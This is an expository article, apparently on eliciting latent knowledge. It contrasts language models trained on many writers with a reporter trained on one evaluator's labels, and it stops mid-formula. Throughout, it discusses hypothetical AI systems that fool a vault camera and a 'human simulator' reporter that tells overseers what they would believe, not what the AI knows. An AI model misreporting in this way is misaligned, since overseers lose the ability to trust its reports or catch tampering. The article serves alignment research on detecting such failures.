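# Imitating Many Writers and Predicting One Evaluator in Language Model Training

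## The two training set-ups and what each learner predicts

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large collection of documents, most of which people wrote for other people to read. The writers know different things, and many of them are wrong about some of what they write. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation working on AI safety, described a different set-up in 2021 as part of a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In this set-up, a model learns to answer questions by training on the answers of a human evaluator, who cannot always see the facts that the questions are about. Both models can be described as learning "what people would say", but they learn from different people, who can see different things, so a remedy for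 one model's errors may do nothing for the other's.

### Next-token training on many writers

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the tokens up to some point in a document and gives a probability to each token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token the writer actually used. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token xᵢ, given the context x₁ … xᵢ₋₁.

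The standard penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.61 if it was one hundredth. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus, and a network minimizes it by matching how often writers continue a given context in each possible way. The loss has no term for truth, so if seven writers in ten continue a sentence with a mistake and three continue it correctly, the network with the lowest loss gives the mistake a probability of 0.7.

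The pretraining experiments in *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026), a paper on how to set the proportions of training data, illustrate who the writers are. They use five sources: scientific preprints, mathematical code, pages from a general web crawl, Reddit posts, and questions and answers from StackExchange. The loss counts each token equally, whether it comes from a physicist's preprint or a stranger's guess on Reddit. Some training text comes from other models rather than human writers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the open model of that name, lists synthetic mathematics and synthetic reasoning text among the data for a later stage of the base model's training, on 100 billion tokens. The models that generated this text are in effect additional writers, with their own habits and errors.

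This training produces a base model, which is a language model that has only learned to predict the next token. It continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer, another question, or the rest of an exam in which the question might appear.

To continue a document well, the model has to infer who is likely to be writing it. Andreas asks what should follow the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so what most writers believe is little help. A good prediction depends on what else someone with this odd belief would be likely to believe, and the network has to infer such beliefs from text alone. Andreas also gives two samples from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. When the prompt describes Pat, a physicist, watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber, the model writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate.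 When Pat has never seen the demonstration before, it writes that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and adds that Pat is wrong. Two samples prove little, but they illustrate his argument. He argues that if the people who wrote a corpus hold incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any given proposition. In his view, the beliefs belong to the individuals whom the model represents in a particular context.

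Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's ratings, or on answers that a program can check. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models adapted with human feedback become worse at predicting what comes next in arbitrary documents.

### Imitative falsehoods

A base model may give a false answer because it has learned its training text badly. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, mentions that GPT-3 answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123. The correct answer is 152,643, and the wrong one is not something people commonly believe. A model can also give a false answer because it has learned the text well. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a common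 misconception.

Lin and colleagues call this kind of answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. The model gives it because people often write it. Showing that an answer is false is not enough to show that it is an imitative falsehood, because the answer must also be likely given the training text. They say only that they think the knuckle question produces an imitative falsehood, and they allow that a model may also get a question wrong because of its wording or style.

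More training on the same text should reduce the multiplication error. If most people who write about knuckles hold the misconception, more training should not make the false knuckle answer less common, and may make it more common. But the corpus may well include doctors who know better, in which case the model has also learned the true answer as a possible continuation, with a lower probability than the false one.

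Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) note in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, while a model trained to write what people rate highly may output errors that the raters cannot detect. When raters cannot detect an error, it may be that nobody who supplied the training signal knew the right answer. Work on eliciting latent knowledge deals with this situation.

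### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report in which ARC set out the problem, describes an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building with many sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The main part of this system is the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible action sequence, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People look at these forecasts and judge whether the outcome is good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure goes through many action sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good. People don't have to understand the actions themselves, and nobody could understand the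 more elaborate plans.

The judgement depends entirely on the video, so an action sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show a false picture, is judged as highly as one that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but do not want to rely on it, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool those cameras too, and partly because the owner would be buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

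The predictor correctly forecast a video that shows a diamond only because of the tampering, so its computation must somewhere account for the tampering. The report doesn't formally define "knowledge", but it lists informal signs of it. One is that some feature of the computation is robustly correlated with the fact in question, and the model achieves a lower loss because of that correlation. The predictor fits this description, so in this sense it knows that the diamond is gone. The knowledge is latent because the predictor's output is a video that doesn't reveal the theft.

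The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output section that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, people could reject any plan that drew the answer "no" without working out how the trick was done. The reporter is difficult to train because its training labels are an evaluator's answers, and an evaluator cannot give reliable answers about events he or she does not understand. The simplest strategy therefore uses only easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the actuators, people can follow everything that happens, and any attempted tampering is extremely obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

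The forum post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the same hope, using a stock trade as its example instead of a vault. An AI system that makes money for its owner buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, and the owner would like to hear about the merger. The system has learned to answer questions only from examples that humans could reliably answer on their own.

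The evaluator's blind spot is the set of facts that the evaluator cannot determine from their observations and knowledge. A related post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, describes an idealised human who uses Bayesian inference to work out from the observations how probable each possible state of the world is, and answers from those probabilities. When two states of the world produce the same observations, such as a real diamond and a perfect fake in front of the same camera, this person gives the same answer in both, however carefully they reason. The SmartVault's evaluator sees the action sequence as well as the video, but cannot tell what a complicated sequence does.

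### The direct translator and the human simulator

To show how the strategy could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the evaluator each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables in which the probability of each depends on the values of certain others. The two nets need not use the same variables. The human evaluator may have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

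A direct translator performs this mapping. It finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and reports the human category that its position falls under, which in the report's terms is what the human *should* believe. A human simulator takes only the first part of the video, the action sequence and the forecast of the rest of the video from the predictor. It then reproduces the inference the evaluator would make and gives the evaluator's answer, which is what the human *would* believe.

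Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. In the training data, the tampering is clumsy. The screen rips, the video shows the tear, and the evaluator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The direct translator also answers "no", because the predictor's variables represent the diamond as being somewhere else. The human simulator answers "no" because a person who saw the torn screen would conclude that something was wrong. Both answers match the label, so both learners have the same loss.

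Later, a stronger AI is in charge, and its search finds a plan in which the screen stays in place, so the camera shows a diamond from beginning to end. The direct translator still answers "no", but the human simulator answers "yes" because a person watching this video would say so. If training has produced the human simulator, asking questions does not help the owner, and the search again favours plans that fool the camera.

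Training on the easy cases does not determine which of the two reporters will result, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, would find. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator, which copies them and so gets a lower loss than the direct translator wherever the evaluator is wrong. The report mostly sets such mistakes aside, because the two reporters tie even on perfect labels, and examines a series of training proposals for breaking the tie. This argument about what could happen in an invented system shows that correct answers on easy cases do not guarantee honest answers on hard ones. Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks fail in this way.

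A human simulator and a base model that repeats the story about knuckles both give an answer that a person would give. But other people have corrected the knuckle story in writing, whereas nobody watching the SmartVault's video can correct the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues mention a possibility that would make the two cases more alike. Large language models may turn out to think mostly in the same concepts as humans, but they may also become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities. If they do become harder to understand, according to their paper, it will be less and less clear whether a model is using words to explain its own beliefs or predicting what a human would say.

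The single evaluator is a simplification. When Christiano and colleagues consider how to obtain better labels, they assume that all humans use the same Bayes net. They add that if people understand different things, collecting labels from many people, each labeling the cases they understand, generally works better. "The human" then stands for an informal combination of them all, which they think leaves the basic picture unchanged. Pooling evaluators shrinks the blind spot to what none of them can determine.

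| | Base model | Reporter in the SmartVault |
|---|---|---|
| Whose words are the target? | Those of whoever wrote the document | Those of the evaluator who labelled the case |
| How many sources? | A great many, who often disagree | One, or several treated as one |
| What can each source see? | Different things for different writers, so that one may know what another gets wrong | The video and the action sequence, but not what lies behind a convincing picture |
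| Does the learner know more or less than the source? | Often less than an expert writer about that writer's subject, though its reading is wider than any one person's | More, on the questions that matter, because it can draw on the predictor's computation |

An obvious approach for the base model is persona conditioning, which means changing the context so that the model gives more weight to one kind of writer. A context that resembles a medical reference work might bring out the doctors' answer about knuckles. For a reporter that has become a human simulator, simulating a different person would help only if that person could see what the screen doesn't show, or if training on better-informed evaluators led the reporter to use the predictor's knowledge even where those evaluators can't see what happened either. The question is whether changing whose answers a model predicts can make its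 own answers true.

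## The two targets written as probabilities, with a worked example

Persona conditioning can make a base model more accurate only if some of the writers in its training text know more than others about the question. The size of the improvement depends on how common the better-informed writers are and how strongly the context points to them. Writing the model's target as a sum over possible writers lets us calculate the improvement. It also shows why changing the context does not improve the accuracy of a reporter that imitates one evaluator.

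### The author mixture

Let c be a context, such as a question and the text before it, and let x be a possible continuation, such as an answer. The author mixture is

p(x | c) = Σ_z p(x | c, z) p(z | c)

where z is the unknown writer, or type of writer. The term p(z | c) is the probability that z is the writer of a text that begins with c, and p(x | c, z) is the probability that z would continue it with x. The symbol Σ_z means that one multiplies these two probabilities for each possible writer and adds up the products.

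In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use an integral instead of a sum because their z is a speaker's state of mind, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The training data contain no label for z. The researchers argue that minimizing the loss brings the model's distribution close to this mixture if the corpus is representative and training converges.

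The context c affects the answer largely through the weights p(z | c). By Bayes' rule, p(z | c) is proportional to p(z) × p(c | z), where p(z) is how common writers of type z are and p(c | z) is how likely such a writer is to produce c. A context that experts often write and others rarely do therefore shifts weight to the experts.

Any distribution over text can be written in this form, so the formula is not evidence of what a network computes. Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set A of propositions, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, whom the text never identifies. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% were consistent with the first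 type, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. The network had learned to write each article as a single type of author, and it produced the types in roughly the same proportions as the corpus.

A prompt of several solved examples looks unlike most documents, so it is less obvious that a model can infer a source from it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) analyzes this case for a model that fits its training distribution exactly. Such a model's completion is an average over hidden "concepts", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, weighted by how well each concept fits the prompt. The paper proves that the prediction error approaches the optimum as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives a signal about the concept that is larger than the error caused by the unusual format.

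### Three types of writer

Suppose that three types of people write about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Experts are 20% of the writers and give the true answer 95% of the time. Ordinary writers are 70% and give it 30% of the time. Hoaxers are 10% and give it 10% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. In a plain context, which says nothing about the writer, the model gives the true answer a probability of

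0.20 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.19 + 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.41.

Now suppose the question follows a passage in the style of a medical textbook. An expert would produce such a passage with probability 0.50, an ordinary writer with probability 0.05 and a hoaxer with probability 0.01. Multiplying these probabilities by the shares of the three types gives 0.100, 0.035 and 0.001, which add up to 0.136. Dividing each product by this total gives the new weights.

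| Type of writer | Share of all writers | Gives the true answer | Probability of writing the textbook-like passage | Weight after the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20% | 95% | 0.50 | 73.5% |
| Ordinary writer | 70% | 30% | 0.05 | 25.7% |
| Hoaxer | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.7% |

With these weights, the probability of the true answer rises to 78%. A passage in the style of a conspiracy forum could instead lower it to 20%, if an expert would write that passage with probability 0.01, an ordinary writer with 0.05 and a hoaxer with 0.50.

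Only the ratios between the three likelihoods matter. If everyone wrote in the style of a textbook equally often, the passage would give no information about the writer, and the model would return to 41%. Persona conditioning therefore needs a style that uninformed people find hard to produce or rarely use. The calculation also assumes that each type of writer is equally accurate in every context, but an ordinary person writing a textbook may check the facts first.

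The weights add up to one, so the result is an average and cannot exceed the accuracy of the best-informed type. In this example the limit is 95%, which the model approaches as the context makes it more certain that an expert is writing. If every type gave the true answer only 10% of the time, no reweighting could raise the probability above 10%.

This limit applies to each question separately, so a model can still do better than all of its writers over a range of questions. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of medical questions and 40% of legal ones, a lawyer is the reverse, and a test has equal numbers of both. The doctor and the lawyer each score 65%. If doctors write 80% of the text on medical questions, lawyers write 80% of the text on legal ones, and the other profession writes the rest, a model that samples from the mixture is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 on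 either subject. That is higher than either person's overall score but lower than the 90% each scores in their own subject.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and for two writers a and b they prove a condition that it must satisfy:

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here x is a test question rather than a continuation, r_a(x) is writer a's expected score on it, g(a | x) is the probability that a is the one writing about it, and E is the average over the test. The condition is that whoever is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. If doctors and lawyers wrote equally often about both subjects, the left-hand side would be zero and the model would score 65%, the same as each of them.

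### One fixed evaluator

The reporter's target is p(a | o, q, e), the probability that the evaluator e gives the answer a to the question q after seeing the observations o. In the SmartVault, o is the video and the action sequence. The target has no sum over writers because only this evaluator's answers serve as labels, so the mixture weight on e is 1 in every context.

Suppose the evaluator watches a video of a convincing fake and is 98% sure that the diamond is on the pedestal. An idealised reporter that has learned this target outputs 98%, even if the question follows a page from a burglary textbook or begins by asking for a security expert's answer. A real network might react to such wording, but none of its training labels came from a better-informed person whom it could imitate in response. A torn screen in the video would change the answer, because it would change what the evaluator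 sees.

An evaluator can also see the decisive clue and fail to understand it. Christiano and colleagues give figures for a case in which a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and help to falsify the camera image. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to really stopping the robber. The evaluator notices the memory accesses but doesn't know what they do, and assigns a 1% chance to each outcome.

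If the diamond then looks safe on camera, the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator therefore gives the diamond a 50% chance of being safe. A direct translator uses the predictor's figures, in which tampering is 49 times as likely as a successful defence, so it puts the chance at about 2%.

### When errors cancel

The calculations so far assume that the model samples, giving each answer as often as its probability indicates. A developer can instead make the model favor its most likely answer by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, in the usual convention, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always gives the most likely answer.

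Suppose that many people write about each question, and that each is independently right 70% of the time. A sampled answer is then right 70% of the time. But on nearly every question, about 70% of the writers support the right answer, so the most likely answer is almost always right. If there are two possible answers, the majority of 11 such writers is right about 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right more than 99.99% of the time.

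*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves general versions of both results. In the paper, transcendence means that a model scores higher than the best expert whose data it learned from. The proofs assume that all the experts face the same distribution of questions and contribute equally to the data. The model with the lowest loss then reproduces the average of the experts' distributions. When it samples at the original probabilities, its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. But if always choosing the model's most likely answer scores higher than the best expert, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

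Even one expert can be enough. Zhang and colleagues consider someone who usually answers correctly but sometimes picks an answer at random. The random picks are spread over all the answers, so the right answer remains the most likely one. The same reasoning works for a group in which each person knows one subject and guesses on the rest. Zhang and colleagues leave open what happens when the experts' weights depend on the question, a case that Abreu and colleagues later studied.

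Shared errors do not cancel out. Suppose again that each writer is right 70% of the time, but they all get the same 30% of questions wrong in the same way. The most likely answer is then right on only 70% of questions, and lowering the temperature does not improve accuracy. Abreu and colleagues consider this the more realistic case, because non-experts often share misconceptions about a topic.

In the knuckle example, the true answer has a probability of 41% in the plain context. If everyone who is wrong tells the arthritis story, that story has 59%, and at a temperature near zero the model almost never gives the true answer. After the textbook-like passage, the true answer has 78%, and the model almost always gives it at the same temperature. Low temperature favors the most probable answer, so the context only has to make the true answer more probable than any single wrong one. If the wrong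 answers were instead divided evenly among three stories, each would have about 20%, and the true answer would already be the most probable in the plain context. Low temperature can get past the 10% limit, but only if people's errors are so scattered that no single wrong answer reaches 10%.

With a single evaluator, the result depends on the cause of the errors. If the evaluator occasionally clicks the wrong button, choosing the most likely answer removes those errors, as it does for the expert who sometimes answers at random. But an evaluator who mistakes the fake for a real diamond will do so every time the same video appears. The reporter then assigns "yes" a probability of 98%, and a lower temperature only brings it closer to 100%.

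### When the writer knows more than the model

In pretraining, the model often has less information than the writers it imitates, whereas the predictor in the SmartVault has more than the person whose answers the reporter imitates. For example, a biographer looks up someone's date of birth and writes it down, and the model has to predict the date without having seen the source. Few biographers write that they don't know when their subject was born, so an admission of ignorance has a low probability under every type of writer, and reweighting those writers can't make it common. The model may accurately represent its uncertainty by spreading probability over hundreds of dates, but a sample contains only one date, stated as firmly as the biographer would have stated it.

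The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* derives this effect from the same kind of sum. Behavior cloning means training a model to give high probability to what human demonstrators did. Let h be something the demonstrator knew and the model cannot see. The model's distribution is then P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h). Sampling x from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then acting as though one had observed it. The post points out that nothing in the output marks the guess. Putting everything the demonstrator knew into the context would solve the problem in theory, but the post considers this impractical because people leave so much unstated.

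Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that the guess can also distort what comes after it. In their smallest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. The records of the expert don't show where the prize is until a box is opened, so a model trained on them gives each box a probability of one half. Once the record shows that the expert chose box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

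When the model makes the choice, it picks box 1 at random but treats this choice as though the expert had made it. It then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

Their solution is to treat the model's own choices as interventions. In causal inference, do(a) means that something outside the modelled process set the action to a. If θ is the position of the prize, then P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), so the model's choice is not evidence about where the prize is. They also simulated a gambler with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in this simulation knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time. In three runs of twenty rounds, the model treated its own choices as evidence and settled mostly on one machine each time, which was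 the wrong machine in two of the runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best machine.

For a language model, θ is whatever the writer knew or intended that the model cannot see. Suppose a user types the first word of a text, the model adds the second, and the user types the third. Ordinary prediction uses all three words as evidence about θ, even though the model produced the second without access to θ. An invented date in one sentence becomes evidence that the writer knows the date, and the following sentences build on it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the context already reveals most of θ, and large when the context is ambiguous. They add that if generated text later enters a training corpus, learning from it will confirm the model's delusions.

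When the evaluator knows less than the learner, the learner omits information instead of inventing it. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that a model imitating a less informed demonstrator will gather information, then discard it and make decisions as poor as the demonstrator's. The post describes this as generally less dangerous than invention, though it could lead people to underestimate the model. That ranking is reasonable for an assistant that wastes some effort, but not for the SmartVault, where the discarded information is that the diamond is gone. The remedies also differ. Adding a reference work to the context can supply a date that a language model would otherwise invent, but the reporter already has access to the information it needs, and adding more will not make it report any of it.

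### Predicting more than any author knew

A base model may also acquire abilities that none of its writers had. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can multiply 53 by 61 and write 3,233, 53 and 61. The model reads 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, and for large primes factoring is far harder than multiplying. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, because the scientists wrote down what they had observed and the model has to predict it.

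The argument also applies to mistakes. People make them without trying, but an outsider must know a person well to predict that person's next one. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being equally error-prone. He claims that the training task continues to reward improvement beyond the human level. He doesn't claim that the models of the time had such powers, and he describes GPT-4 as still less smart than a human in many ways.

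*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online material for a book, makes a similar comparison with an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar individually rather than to play an average drunk. Similarly, a long and distinctive context can put nearly all the mixture's weight on one writer. The model averages only over writers consistent with the context.

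Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised two objections that affect how much it proves. One was that the title is about what trained models are, while the examples concern only their training task, and a network may never learn to do the hardest parts of that task. Another reader accepted the conclusion but rejected the step in which Yudkowsky calls the task harder than being an actual human. Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading in the comments, that doing the task perfectly is harder than doing it as well as a human does, which is also true of chess and of calculating the digits of π. On this reading, the argument refutes the idea that training on human text must limit a model to human ability, but it doesn't show that any particular model has exceeded that level.

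Such abilities make a model's answers true only where the text it predicts is true. The person who listed the primes started with the factors, and the scientists had seen their results. To reach the same answers, the model needs an ability that these writers lacked. Where most writers repeat the story about knuckles, the same ability makes the model better at predicting that story. Being able to work out the correct answer can even help the model predict an error. Someone who forgets to carry a one when adding gets a sum that is wrong in a predictable way, and the easiest way to predict that sum may be to work out the correct one first.

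A strong base model could therefore represent the truth internally and still output the mistake, much as the SmartVault's predictor forecasts a picture that shows the diamond even though it is gone. Persona conditioning can still correct the mistake if some writers in the corpus knew the truth.

If no writer knew the answer, the model might still work it out by combining what different writers wrote. One writer may know where a woman works, and another may know which city that company is in. A model that has learned both facts could name the city she works in, although neither writer could. Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization. The weighted average does not limit it, because the question never came up in the training text and the answer depends on how the network generalizes.

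### What each loss rewards

The two kinds of training also differ in how strongly they favor a false answer. In the plain context of the knuckle example, a model gets the lowest possible average loss, 0.68, by assigning a probability of 41% to the true answer and 59% to the arthritis story. A more truthful model that assigns 95% to the true answer and 5% to the story has an average loss of 1.79, so training on this text would lower the probability it assigns to the true answer.

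When the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss as reporters. Suppose instead that every case looks clear to the evaluator, but one label in a thousand is wrong because the evaluator consistently misreads something. The human simulator reproduces the misreading and has a loss of zero. The direct translator can't predict which labels will be wrong, so the best it can do is assign every label a 0.1% chance of error, which gives an average loss of about 0.008. The difference is tiny compared with the one in the knuckle example, but every systematic error adds to the human simulator's advantage. Random slips favor neither reporter, because the human simulator can't predict them either.

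Christiano and colleagues accept that avoiding this advantage would in some sense require labels with no systematic errors at all, but they think the problem may be manageable. If the learning procedure were already biased towards the direct translator, a few bad labels would not reverse that bias. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, it could tolerate an error rate significantly below one in 10,000. They also suggest changing the loss so that it penalises the reporter only when the evaluator finds its answer unambiguously worse than an alternative. The evaluator's arbitrary habits would then stop counting against the direct translator. The evaluator's confident mistakes would still count against it, so they propose training another AI system to point out how the evaluator might be wrong, in the hope that the evaluator will then decline to judge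 the doubtful cases.

These measures depend on errors being rare, but in the knuckle example errors make up most of the text. Cleaner labels can at best bring the two reporters back to a tie. Which one training then produces depends on other factors, such as which is simpler for the network to represent or takes less computation.

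## What proofs and counterexamples show about a single evaluator

Better labels could distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator if they covered cases where the two reporters answer differently. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin with the data, and treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world in which this training produces a reporter that gives a plainly false answer despite having the information to answer correctly, and the builder has to revise the proposal.

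The breaker's world only has to be possible, so a counterexample doesn't show that a method would fail with real networks. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Training on easy questions alone fails by this standard, because the human simulator answers all of them correctly.

### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

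In the builder's next proposal, a trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool a colleague who sees only the video and the actions, and then writes the labels. Because the operator chose the actions to falsify the video, these labels can be correct even when no observer could tell what happened.

Christiano et al. imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. A colleague thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the colleague disagrees with the label, while the direct translator matches it.

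The operator is in effect a second source who knows more than the colleague. But both people understand the world the same way, and the colleague could follow the trick if the operator explained it. The breaker therefore proposes a reporter that simulates neither person and instead makes the best inference it can from the video and the actions, using everything in the human model of the world. This reporter checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, finds number 9, and gives the operator's answer.

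This reporter could still miss a trick that is hard to infer, but the direct translator would do no better, so no training case favors it. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter that searches as well as the predictor will find it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator cannot report it.

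The two reporters differ once a stronger AI exploits something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The best inference in the human model shows nothing wrong. Predicting the operator's answer instead may not help, because a human operator could have found this attack only by luck and would be as surprised as the colleague.

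### Pools of labellers

Suppose each labeller thinks of three of the hundred vulnerabilities at random, and a pool detects the tampering if any member thinks of the right one. A single labeller misses vulnerability 9 97% of the time, a pool of 50 misses it 22% of the time, and a pool of 200 misses it 0.2% of the time. The transistor attack isn't one of the hundred, so all 200 people miss it every time. Adding labellers therefore moves the labels toward the best inference in the human model, but not past it.

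How the pool combines its answers also matters. Only about six of the 200 labellers will think of vulnerability 9, so the pool would declare the camera sound by majority vote. The pool has to let the few people who understand a case decide it.

Christiano and colleagues recommend that anyone who had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice use labels from different people who might make different mistakes, along with a small amount of extremely careful data. They would also train several reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reports tampering. A single alarm deserves attention because a reporter that simulates people is unlikely to raise one that people would not have raised. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

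### Extending what people understand

If human knowledge sets the limit, the builder can try to extend that knowledge with AI assistants, which could help people run experiments, test hypotheses and learn what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work well. An operator with the new knowledge could then set up tampering that the old human model cannot explain, and a reporter confined to that model would get the label wrong.

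The breaker replies that explaining the predictor's knowledge to people might take far more computation than the predictor needed to acquire it by gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They think the second could well take much more computation to train. They want a solution that takes only a little more computation than training the unsafe system, since a large difference would tempt developers to use the unsafe one. Within that limit, people might learn only part of the predictor's knowledge, and a reporter that simulates these better-informed people would still pass every test.

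Imitative generalization tries to avoid this problem by having a program search for the knowledge directly. The program considers possible changes to the human model of the world and learns how a person who adopted each change would forecast the videos. It keeps the change that gives the best forecasts, after penalizing changes that people find improbable. A person then uses the improved model to operate the SmartVault and write the labels.

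In the breaker's counterexample, the model that forecasts best has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", or uses those names with different meanings. Someone could use it to forecast every video and still not know where the diamond is. Finding out would require translating between two models of the world, which is the problem the reporter was supposed to solve. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data are not enough and that the training procedure must favor the direct translator.

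### When copying the evaluator earns the most reward

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about training on an evaluator's judgements. It uses causal influence diagrams, networks of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with some variables marked as an agent's decisions or its reward.

Let Y be the true answer to a question q, and let k be everything the trained system can observe. Let E be the answer the evaluator believes to be correct, and D the answer the system gives. The reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The reward cannot depend directly on Y if the evaluator cannot observe Y.

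An honest system gives the value of Y that it considers most probable given k. In one of the paper's examples, a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, the referee's call is false but still honest. An evaluation simulator instead gives the most probable value of E. The term is a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator may be a machine.

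The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, in some training situation,

argmax_y P(E = y | q, k) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | q, k)

where argmax_y means the value of y with the highest probability. In words, the system's best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from its best guess about the truth. Theorem 5.1 states that if training includes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. The proof is short: the reward is highest for agreeing with the evaluator, so an agent that maximizes it must give the evaluator's probable answer even where it believes another.

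Suppose a faint reflection in the video reveals that the diamond is gone, and the evaluator overlooks such reflections nine times in ten. A reporter that answers "gone" scores 0.1 on average, and one that answers "still there" scores 0.9. If the evaluator overlooked reflections only four times in ten, and at random, "gone" would average 0.6 and "still there" 0.4. But if these oversights all occurred in videos recorded at night, a reporter that can detect the pattern would score highest by answering "still there" for the night videos and "gone" for the rest. Whether the system can learn a mistake therefore depends on what it can observe as well as on how often the evaluator errs.

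This reward is more forgiving than the logarithmic loss, under which a reporter gains from predicting even a 40% chance of error. Under either, a better model of the evaluator makes seemingly random errors predictable. Christiano and colleagues mention that Yudkowsky expects such errors to be a problem for sufficiently powerful AI, because the best predictor of the labels will always take into account the person who gives them.

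Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic, and think that even an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable with enough care. If only a few bad labels caused training to favor the human simulator, those labels would have an unusually large influence on the reporter's answers in confusing cases. Developers could trace that influence, then discard or recheck the labels. Christiano and colleagues warn against reducing the number of examples the reporter needs by having it share more of the predictor's machinery. The predictor may already contain a good model of human behavior, and a reporter that reuses it could become a human simulator more easily.

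### When the feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training. Let S be the set of training situations, which the paper defines as probability distributions over the environment. Suppose that

argmax_y P(E = y | q, k) = argmax_y P(Y = y | q, k)

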